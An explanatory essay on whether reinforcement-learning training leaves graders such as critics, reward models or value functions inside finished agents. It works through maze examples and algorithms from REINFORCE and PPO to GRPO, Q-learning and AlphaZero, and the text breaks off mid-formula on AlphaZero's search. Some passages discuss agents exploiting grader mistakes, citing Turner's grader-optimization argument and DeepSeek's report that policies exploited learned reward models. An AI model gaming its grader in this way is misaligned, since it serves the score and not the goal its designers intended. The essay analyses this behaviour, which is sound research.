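# Do reinforcement learning training processes create graders, and when do agents end up containing them?

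## What a grader is, and what it means for an agent to contain one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. Most of its algorithms involve a grader, which is any function, coded or learned, that assigns a score to a state, an action, a plan or an answer. For example, a grader might score how promising a board position is or how good an answer looks.

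Some graders exist only to train the agent, and engineers remove them once training ends. Others stay in the finished system and score its options every time it acts. A network may also have learned to score options internally even though nobody built a grader into it, which is much harder to check from outside. These cases look alike in casual talk about what an agent "values", so it helps to define some terms before asking which of them occur.

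### The basic vocabulary, in a small maze

Suppose an agent starts at the only junction in a maze with one exit. The right-hand corridor reaches the exit in three moves and the left-hand corridor in five. The agent loses one point for each move and gains ten for reaching the exit.

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the cell it stands on. (Real mazes are less kind. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an agent may see only what is in front of it, and that one view of a door could fit many locations. Assume that this agent always knows its cell.) A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing actions:

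$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The agent chooses its action at time $t$ at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Before training, the agent in the maze is equally likely to go either way at the junction, and then it walks straight on to the exit. The *actor* is the part of a system that carries the policy.

The *reward function* $R$ issues a number after each action:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

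Here that number is −1 for an ordinary move and +9 for the move that reaches the exit (ten points less the cost of the move). The *return* adds up the rewards from some moment onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting alone would favour the shorter corridor even if moves had no penalty. Each move in this maze already subtracts a point, so we can set $\gamma = 1$. The right-hand corridor then returns −1 − 1 + 9 = 7, and the left-hand corridor returns 5.

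A *value function* is an estimate of the return to expect. It comes in one version for states and another for actions taken in a state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

Both assume that the agent follows $\pi$ from then on. For the coin-tosser, $V$ at the junction is 6, halfway between 7 and 5. The *advantage* is how much better an action is than the average expected from that state:

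$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

| At the junction | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first move | −1 | −1 |
| $Q$ | 5 | 7 |
| Advantage | −1 | +1 |

A learner can fill in such a table without walking every corridor to its end. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on the field's key concepts, explains that the value of a starting point is the reward for being there plus the value of wherever the agent lands next. One cell into the right-hand corridor, the remaining return is 8, so turning right is worth −1 + 8 = 7. A learned value function is called a *critic* when it is used during training to show the actor which actions turned out better than expected.

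### Reward function, reward model and value function

All of these are graders, and people often mix them up. At the junction, the reward function gives the same −1 for a step in either direction, while the value function distinguishes the good turn from the bad one because it accounts for all later rewards.

Engineers use a *reward model* when nobody can write the reward function down. Suppose the owners of the maze want the agent to walk gracefully. They cannot code grace, but they can watch two recorded walks and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a model that gives the preferred walk of each pair a higher score, and use its scores as the training signal. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes such a model of human preferences as one that "acts as a reward function for optimization". When the agent is a language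 model, people compare written answers instead of walks, and the policy is the language model itself. The scores then go into estimates of $V$ and $Q$, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so one grader supplies the data from which another learns.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the difference in two questions. For a reward model, the question is "How good is this whole answer?" and for a value function it is "How much reward remains from here?" Value also depends on the policy, so it can change during training. If the agent in the maze stops tossing coins and always turns right, the value of the junction rises from 6 to 7. The reward for each move stays the same, and a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons still gives the same walk the same score.

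Reward models and value functions are easy to confuse partly because of how engineers build them. In language-model work, each can be a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number, so the architecture alone is a poor guide to which is which. The two differ in their target, the quantity that the engineers trained the number to match.

### Training and run time

It also matters when the system consults a grader. *Run time* is the period in which the agent chooses actions. Training is the updating of its weights, the adjustable numbers $\theta$ that fix its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* writes these as separate processes, with the updating on a slower time scale:

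$$a_t = \pi(z_t; \theta_t) \qquad \theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the agent's internal state and $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm. A value function can enter through either equation.

Suppose the grader enters only through the learning algorithm, as a critic. When the coin-tossing agent turns right and collects 7 where the critic predicted 6, the algorithm makes a right turn slightly more probable. When it turns left and collects 5, the algorithm makes a left turn less probable. After enough runs, the agent nearly always turns right. Deleting the critic at that point does not change the agent's behaviour, because the actor never used its predictions and the critic's influence remains only in the actor's weights.

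Suppose the agent has no separate actor. At the junction, it looks up 7 and 5 in the table and takes the larger. Without the table, it cannot choose. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes such *value-based* methods as deriving the policy implicitly, typically by choosing the option with the highest estimated value. The same paper places REINFORCE and GRPO at the other extreme, since they optimize the policy directly and need no explicit value function. They still need a reward, so some grader takes part in training, but it doesn't have to remain afterward.

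The policy of the agent with the table consists of its value function and an instruction to choose the action with the highest value. Introductory courses can blur this difference between agents. Willamette University's *Components of Reinforcement Learning*, for example, tells students that the policy is the core of the agent and that the other components serve only to change and improve it, which is true of the agent trained with a critic but not of the agent with the table.

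The same learned model can also be used both during training and at run time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists two uses for a trained reward model. It can provide the reward while a language model learns, or it can rank several finished answers so that the system returns the best one. Whether a reward model belongs to training or to run time therefore depends on how it is deployed.

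Textbook diagrams differ on whether the agent computes its own reward. One figure in *Reinforcement Learning* has the agent do so by comparing its internal state with its goal. A few pages later, the same survey assumes that the environment sends the reward, and OpenAI draws it that way too. Both conventions are reasonable, so the diagrams don't settle what is inside the agent. A better test is to ask which computations run and affect the agent's choice when it picks an action.

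### Why "grader" and not "critic"

The question comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In the 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker, criticized designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the designers want the trained actor to be motivated to get the highest score it can. Turner argued that such an actor has reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

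A reader asked in the comments why Turner wrote "grader" instead of the more traditional "critic". Turner answered that he objected to actor/grader motivation but not to actor/critic training. He had worried that "critic" would make people think he opposed using an evaluative model to provide gradients, the signals that direct each change to the actor's weights. The reader then suggested the terms "inference algorithm", which runs when the system acts, and "learning algorithm", which changes its weights. These terms describe the same distinction as the two equations above.

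This means that a critic in the training code is not evidence that the resulting agent seeks high scores, nor does the success of an agent trained with a critic count against Turner's complaint. But the exchange does not settle what it takes for an inference algorithm to include a grader. Saying that such an algorithm "has a grader" can describe at least four situations.

### Four senses of having a grader

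The weakest is the *implied grader*, a scoring function that an observer can compute from the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent computes it. For example, an agent whose only rule is "turn right at the junction" contains no scores, but an observer can still write a function that gives right a 1 and left a 0, and the agent always picks the maximum. One commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* pointed out that any function can be described this way, as a search for the maximum of an objective that assigns 1 to the function's actual output and 0 to everything else.

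So every agent with a fixed rule has an implied grader, and we learn almost nothing about an agent from the fact that it has one. The scores are not unique, since 7 and 5 fit the one-line agent as well as 1 and 0. Saying that an agent has an implied grader is somewhat more informative if a short scoring function, such as "fewest moves to the exit", predicts the agent's turns in hundreds of mazes that were not in its training. Even then, the agent may be following a rule of thumb that happens to give the same turns.

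A *represented grader* is a score that a researcher can read from the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input. Suppose a small network trained on many mazes replaces the one-line agent. The researcher records its activations in each cell and fits a simple formula, called a probe, that recovers the expected return from them, which is 7 at the junction and 8 one cell to the right. This shows more than the agent's behaviour could, but the agent may not use the score to choose its actions. For instance, if the engineers trained the actor and a critic on shared layers, those layers may still carry the critic's estimate after the critic's output layer is removed, while the actor chooses its turn from something else, such as a memorized pattern of walls. If the researcher overwrote the estimate with a 2, such an agent would still turn right.

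With a *used grader* the overwriting does change the choice. The agent computes a score at run time, and the score causally affects which option it takes. The plainest case is the agent with the table, whose rule OpenAI's chapter writes for the optimal value function as

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where "arg max" means the action with the highest score. Swap the 7 and the 5 and this agent turns left. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a used grader by construction, because its search consults a learned value network at every move. In a network that nobody designed this way, a researcher has to intervene on the score and watch the action. A null result needs care, since the network may hold a second copy of the estimate somewhere else. And the effect can be partial: a score that tips only close decisions is still in use.

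The strongest sense is *grader-optimization*, Turner's term for what an agent does when its main or only aim is to make a grader's output high. In December 2022 he clarified that the term does not cover every optimization that includes a grader. If he considers five plans for a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he uses an internal grader of fun but is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and execute the plan he would rate as most fun.

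Adding a third opening at the maze's junction can show this difference too. Suppose this opening leads to a dead end with an exit painted on the wall, and the grader, which was trained on mazes without paintings, scores it at 9. An agent that uses the grader to get out may well walk into the dead end by mistake, and we couldn't tell from the trip alone what it wanted. Now suppose the agent is told that the exit is painted, but the grader is unchanged. An agent that wants to get out disregards the 9 and turns right. A grader-optimizer goes to the painted exit anyway because the grade is still 9, and given more time it would look for a painting with a higher grade.

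This test only works on an agent that has some knowledge apart from its grader. The agent with the table has nothing else to consult, so we can't use the painted door to tell whether it merely uses its scores or aims at them. The distinction may not mean much for a system that simple.

An agent that contains a grader in one sense also contains one in every weaker sense. An agent that aims at grades has to predict them and choose by its predictions, so it uses a score. A score in use must exist somewhere in the running system, where a researcher could in principle read it, and any behaviour implies some grader. But the graders in the different senses can be different functions. For example, a network can represent the distance to the exit and still behave as if it scored only right turns.

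Whether reinforcement learning leaves a grader inside an agent therefore depends on the sense meant. In the implied sense, the answer is always yes, which is uninteresting. Whether the agent contains a used grader depends first on the training algorithm, since some algorithms produce agents that use the value function to choose actions, while others need it only during training.

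## Critics and value functions in standard reinforcement learning algorithms

The maze agent that trained with a critic would behave the same without its grader, while the agent with the table needs one to choose actions. Most standard algorithms produce an agent like one of these two. Policy-gradient methods adjust an actor's weights directly, and any value function they learn only helps make those adjustments. Value-based methods learn scores for actions and use those scores to choose between them.

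### REINFORCE and the baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. It learns a policy and nothing else. The agent plays an episode to the end, and the algorithm then makes every action in it more probable in proportion to the return $G$:

$$\hat{g} = G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. A large positive return moves the weights far in that direction, a return of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative return moves them the opposite way. Over many episodes these updates average out to the true policy gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest, and the only grader they require is the reward function.

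The estimate is very noisy, though. The update reinforces every action in a successful episode equally, including the mistakes. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others, so the noise grows with episode length.

A *baseline* reduces the noise. It is a number $b(s)$, which may depend on the state, that the algorithm subtracts from the return before pushing. The subtraction leaves the average push unchanged, because the part that involves $b$ averages to zero:

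$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second uses the fact that the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The argument requires that $b$ not depend on the action the agent is about to take. The natural choice for $b$ is the value function $V(s)$, because $G - V(s)$ estimates the advantage, and Schulman and colleagues note that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

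Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, each with an adjustable number called a *logit*. The logits are equal, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent picks A and gets a return of 1. The critic predicted 0.4, so the advantage is 0.6. For this policy, the direction that favours A is +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 0.5, A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's falls by the same amount. The resulting gap of 0.30 gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.3})$, or about 0.57. Without a baseline, the update uses the full return of 1, so the gap is 0.50 and A's probability rises to about 0.62.

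Lowering the step size would also make the step smaller, so to see what the baseline does, we have to look at both actions. Suppose A always returns 1 and B always returns 0. The table shows how much one episode widens the gap between the logits in A's favour.

| Baseline | If the agent picks A | If it picks B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
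| 0.4 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

Without a baseline, an episode with B produces no update. With the critic's estimate of 0.4 as the baseline, the return of 0 is lower than expected, so the algorithm makes B less probable. The true value of the state under this policy is 0.5, and using it as the baseline removes the noise entirely. A baseline of 2 triples the noise compared with no baseline, and picking the better action then makes that action less probable. But the average update is the same in every row, so a bad critic used as a baseline slows learning without biasing it. After training, the agent needs only its two logits.

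### Actor-critic methods and PPO

Actor-critic methods also use the value function for a second purpose. Instead of waiting for the rest of the episode, the algorithm puts the critic's estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come, which is known as *bootstrapping*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When $V$ is exact, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage on average, but errors in $V$ go directly into the actor's update. For the coin-tossing agent in the maze, the junction is worth 6. A left turn gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with a remaining return of 6, so its advantage is −1 + 6 − 6 = −1. If the critic mistakenly values that cell at 9, $\delta_t$ becomes −1 + 9 − 6 = +2, and the algorithm makes the worse turn more probable. Schulman and colleagues call this kind of bias more pernicious than noise because more samples can average out noise but not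 bias. Even after the critic is deleted, it can affect the agent through mistakes already trained into the actor.

Their *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) lets the engineer decide how far to rely on the critic:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term remains, and the estimate relies entirely on the critic's value for the next state to account for later rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, which is the plain baseline again. If the agent that turned left walks to the exit and collects 5, it gets an advantage of 5 − 6 = −1, however badly the critic scored the cells along the way. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ accept some bias in exchange for less noise than at $\lambda = 1$.

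Proximal policy optimization (PPO) combines these advantage estimates with a limit on how far each update can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on the same batch of experience, and found that doing this with the ordinary gradient often changed the policy so much that it ruined it. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one:

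$$L^{CLIP} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action stops gaining once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. In the example with two actions, the rise from 0.50 to 0.57 is a ratio of about 1.15, so further steps on that sample would still have an effect, but they would have none at 0.62, where the ratio is about 1.24. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy.

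PPO therefore learns both a policy and a value function, but it uses the value function only to compute $\hat{A}_t$. Running one of these robots requires only the policy network, which in these experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the action is sampled.

### When actor and critic share a trunk

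In those robotics experiments the actor and the critic were separate networks. Often they are one network with a common *trunk*, the layers that process the input, and two small output layers called heads. PPO then trains both at once by maximizing a combined objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[L_t^{CLIP} - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{targ}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\big]$$

The first term trains the policy, the second penalizes errors in the predicted value, and the third rewards some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. All three use the same weights $\theta$, so each update changes the trunk partly to improve the predictions of return. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this sharing as common practice, especially when the agent learns from images. Features learned for one head can help the other, but the two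 objectives can also favor conflicting changes to the trunk.

Deleting the value head leaves these features in place, and the policy head still takes the same activations as input. An agent with a shared trunk may therefore keep a represented grader, whether or not the policy head uses it.

For language models, however, the critic is typically a whole second model, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). It often starts as a copy of the initial policy or the reward model. Deleting the critic then removes every weight that the value loss trained. The actor may still represent its chances of success, but not because it shared layers with a critic. Some recent methods share a backbone between the actor and critic to save memory, so one has to check each system.

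### GRPO, a baseline without a critic

In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action is the next token. A critic the same size as the model being trained requires a lot of additional compute and memory. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it has to process every sampled answer in full, once to estimate values and again to update its own weights. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a critic with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB of memory, including its optimizer state.

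*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid this cost. The paper gives a second reason too: the reward usually comes only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token before it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that paper, and scores each finished answer. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

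$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and the policy update then uses PPO's clipping. For a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the advantages are zero and the question provides no learning signal. If only one is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

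The group mean estimates a value, the expected reward from the prompt onwards, by trying the question several times. The algorithm computes this number afresh for each question and then discards it. No network learns to predict it, so there is never a learned value function to keep or delete. This also reduces the number of models held in memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the current policy, a reference policy and a value function for PPO, but only the two policies for GRPO.

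The group mean in GRPO includes the answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the action, but this is harmless. A related method, RLOO, compares each answer with the mean of the *other* answers, which gives +2/3 and −2/3 in the example. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives +1/2 and −1/2. These are three quarters of the RLOO values for every answer, so the direction of the update is the same.

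The more serious drawback is that a good step and a useless one in the same answer get equal credit. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version in which a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end after it. This assigns credit more precisely without a critic, but requires another grader to score the steps.

GRPO also needs something to grade the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero using rules that checked the final answer and its format. They avoided learned reward models because the policy tended to exploit them. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The grading rules were never part of the network, and the finished model generates tokens without them.

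### Whether critics earn their place in language-model training

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers stopped using critics. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes this to two arguments, that critics required too much compute and that their estimates were too unreliable to justify it. Critics clearly add compute, but the evidence on their reliability is more mixed.

DeepSeek-AI compared PPO with GRPO on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close with $\lambda$ at 1.0. At 1.0 the critic serves only as a baseline, so bootstrapping seems to have caused most of PPO's shortfall at 0.95. According to the company, a long chain of reasoning often includes reflection and revision, so the first part of an answer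 is a poor predictor of whether the end will be right.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes another, simpler problem with $\lambda = 0.95$. The reward comes at the end of the answer, and its weight shrinks by 5% for each token before that. A hundred tokens earlier, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so nearly all of the signal for the early tokens comes from the critic's own estimates.

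Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how accurate those guesses are by restarting a model from the middle of its own answers. For each reasoning step, they sampled 256 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer, which gave them a close approximation of the true value. They treated a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that figure. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's critic started low and rose to 65% during training. They also tested whether the critic could identify the highest-value step among five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it did about as well as picking at random.

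This critic's training was adequate by the usual standard. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can reach that range by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify which step within a solution was the good one. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports this pattern as "value flattening", in which critics track differences between answers but miss changes in value within an answer. Training with the *VinePPO* critic did improve the actor, but the critic would have been nearly useless for choosing the model's next reasoning step.

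Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's learned critic with fresh samples. Their method, VinePPO, restarts the model from each reasoning step, generates nine continuations by default, and uses their average reward as the value. The rest of PPO stayed the same. Each iteration took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in fewer iterations, and needed about 1.5 and 3 times less time overall, respectively. So accurate values for individual steps do help, but the learned critic in this experiment failed to supply them.

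Yue and colleagues, at ByteDance, argue that the critic can be repaired. They first train it for 50 steps on answers from a fixed policy, before the actor starts to learn. The critic starts as a copy of a reward model that learned to score only finished answers, so without this training its scores for unfinished answers are badly off. They also train the critic on complete returns ($\lambda = 1$) while the actor uses a smaller $\lambda$, which they move closer to 1 as answers get longer. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

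| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's reported result) | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ for actor and critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

The drop from 60 to 11 is good evidence that a badly initialized critic can wreck training. The lead of 10 points over DAPO is weaker evidence that a critic is better than none, because VAPO also adds a loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers. Without that loss, the lead is 4 points, measured on one competition with one base model.

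The broadest comparison so far is by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, who ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same objective for the actor, so that the two differed in how they estimated advantages, and varied the batch size (the number of episodes per update). Their account of the result rests on how closely the estimated gradient points along the true one, which they approximate as

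$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat{g}_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the best alignment that any batch size can reach. A bootstrapping critic lowers $\nu$, which helps small batches, but its errors also lower $c$, and extra data cannot correct this. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. PPO's estimate is then better for batches up to about 433, and GRPO's for larger ones.

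The training runs mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, and GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On long tasks in a computer terminal with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The more compute-efficient method also changed with batch size. PPO at a batch of 128 matched GRPO at 512 using about a quarter of the GPU time, while at 2,048 GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, and both models are small by current standards, so the exact crossover points may not generalize.

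This helps reconcile the earlier papers. VAPO made its updates in batches of 512, smaller than the 1,024 at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in the mathematics runs. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also fits, since it found that PPO with a carefully trained critic matched or beat a group-based method while sampling just one answer per question. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a critic learned more from each sample. A critic seems worth having when samples are scarce or take a lot of compute to generate, which is increasingly the case as models take on longer tasks. In the most extreme case among Wei and colleagues' control tasks, longer episodes raised the crossover batch size from 4 to 65,536.

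None of this would leave a critic inside the deployed model. If anything, the newer critics are even less suited to run time. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the critic also saw information hidden from the actor: the reference answer and a solution for mathematics problems, or the grading tests for terminal tasks. This makes the critic's task easier during training, but a critic that depends on the reference answer cannot score options for the deployed model, because nobody has that answer when a user asks a new question.

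A critic can still be used after the run that produced it, though. *Unlocking the Critic* takes an actor and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes the critic, calibrates its scores, and then continues training the actor with those scores as the only reward. The value function now serves as the reward function, but it still has no part in producing the model's answers.

### Q-learning and DQN

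Value-based methods drop the actor instead. Q-learning keeps a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and after every move it adjusts the score towards the reward plus the best score available from the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

In the maze, all the scores start at 0, $\alpha = 1$, and the agent first walks down the right-hand corridor three times. The first walk gives the final move a score of 9. The second gives the move before it −1 + 9 = 8, and the third gives the right turn at the junction −1 + 8 = 7. After five walks down the left-hand corridor, the left turn has a score of 5. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

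Nothing else has to learn from these numbers. When a score changes enough to alter the ranking, the agent's behaviour changes on the next move. Taking the maximum is itself the policy improvement step. The coin-tossing agent had an expected return of 6, and an agent that reads the coin-tosser's own scores of 5 and 7 and always takes the larger gets 7. (The maximum also has a tendency to pick out scores that are too high by mistake.)

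A table won't work for a video game with more possible screens than anyone could list. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed for Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a score for each possible action. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. As with the table in the maze, there is no separate actor, so the grader is the agent.

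A REINFORCE agent's policy network also outputs one number per action, and these logits could be called scores, but training doesn't make them match returns as it does with Q-learning's scores. In the example where action A always returns 1 and B always returns 0, Q-learning settles on scores of 1 and 0, which are predictions that an observer could check. REINFORCE keeps widening the gap between the logits for as long as training continues. A gap of 5 or 10 makes the agent choose A nearly every time, but neither number estimates a return.

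A DQN agent also tolerates a kind of error that would spoil PPO's updates. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change its choices, because they depend only on the ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues make the same point when explaining their test with five next steps. They say value-based methods need a correct ranking more than accurate values, whereas PPO depends heavily on accuracy. Their critic did poorly at both ranking the steps and estimating their values.

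### Training an actor with Q, or searching over Q

Finding the highest-scoring action is easy when the only options are a handful of joystick moves. But a robot arm can move by any amount in any direction, so its possible actions can't be listed and scored one by one. Schulman and colleagues noted in the 2017 PPO paper that nobody had yet shown DQN to work well on standard tests with continuous actions like these. Researchers have dealt with this problem in two ways, which differ in what remains in the finished robot.

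Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a Q-function and also an actor $\mu_\theta$ that outputs an action directly. It trains the actor to produce actions that the Q-function scores highly, by following the slope of the score:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)}\big]$$

If a slightly firmer grip would score higher, the update makes the actor grip slightly more firmly. Soft actor-critic (SAC) works in much the same way, but its actor samples actions from a distribution, and it adds a bonus for keeping that distribution wide. *Le Critique* (2026) accordingly groups DDPG and SAC with PPO, as methods in which the value function serves as a critic, and lists DQN separately as value-based control. After training, the actor in DDPG or SAC can run the robot without the critic.

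These actors are still more closely connected to their grader than a PPO actor is. PPO makes an action more likely after the agent has tried it and the result was better than expected. DDPG moves the actor towards actions that the Q-function predicts will be better, whether or not the robot has tried them. If the Q-function mistakenly scores a crushing grip highly, training pushes the actor towards crushing things until new experience corrects the score. If training stops before then, the actor keeps the habit even after the Q-function is gone, because it doesn't call the Q-function to choose its actions.

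QT-Opt, a system that Google researchers built for robotic grasping, has no actor network. It learns a Q-function that uses a camera image to score a possible gripper movement by how likely the grasp is to succeed. To choose a movement, the robot scores a random sample of candidates, then samples and scores new candidates close to the best ones, and carries out the one with the highest score. The robot repeats this search at every step while it is working, so the Q-function is a used grader.

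DDPG and QT-Opt can learn the same kind of Q-function from the same kind of data. DDPG also trains a second network, then chooses each action with a single pass through it. QT-Opt doesn't train this second network, but it has to evaluate the Q-function many times for every movement. So we can't tell whether a finished agent contains $Q$ just from knowing that the algorithm learns it. An engineer could also combine the two approaches by letting a SAC actor propose several actions and using the Q-function to pick among them. That agent would have a grader at run time, although SAC does not require one.

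## How AlphaZero's tree search uses a learned value network

AlphaZero is an agent in which an actor proposes actions and a value function helps to choose between them. It has one neural network with two outputs. From a board position $s$, the network computes

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The *policy head* outputs $p$, a probability for each legal move, and the *value head* outputs $v$, an estimate of the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before every move, the program looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations and uses $v$ to score the positions in it.

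*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes this search for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. Older programs with this kind of search scored a position by playing quick simulated games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't play these simulated games, so their scores for unfinished games come from the value head alone.

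### One simulation, step by step

A search consists of many simulations, and each one normally adds a position to the tree. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores the network's probability for the move (its *prior*, $P$), the number of simulations that have passed through it (its *visits*, $N$), and the average score of those simulations ($Q$). Each simulation starts at the current position, the *root*, and picks the move with the highest selection score:

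$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

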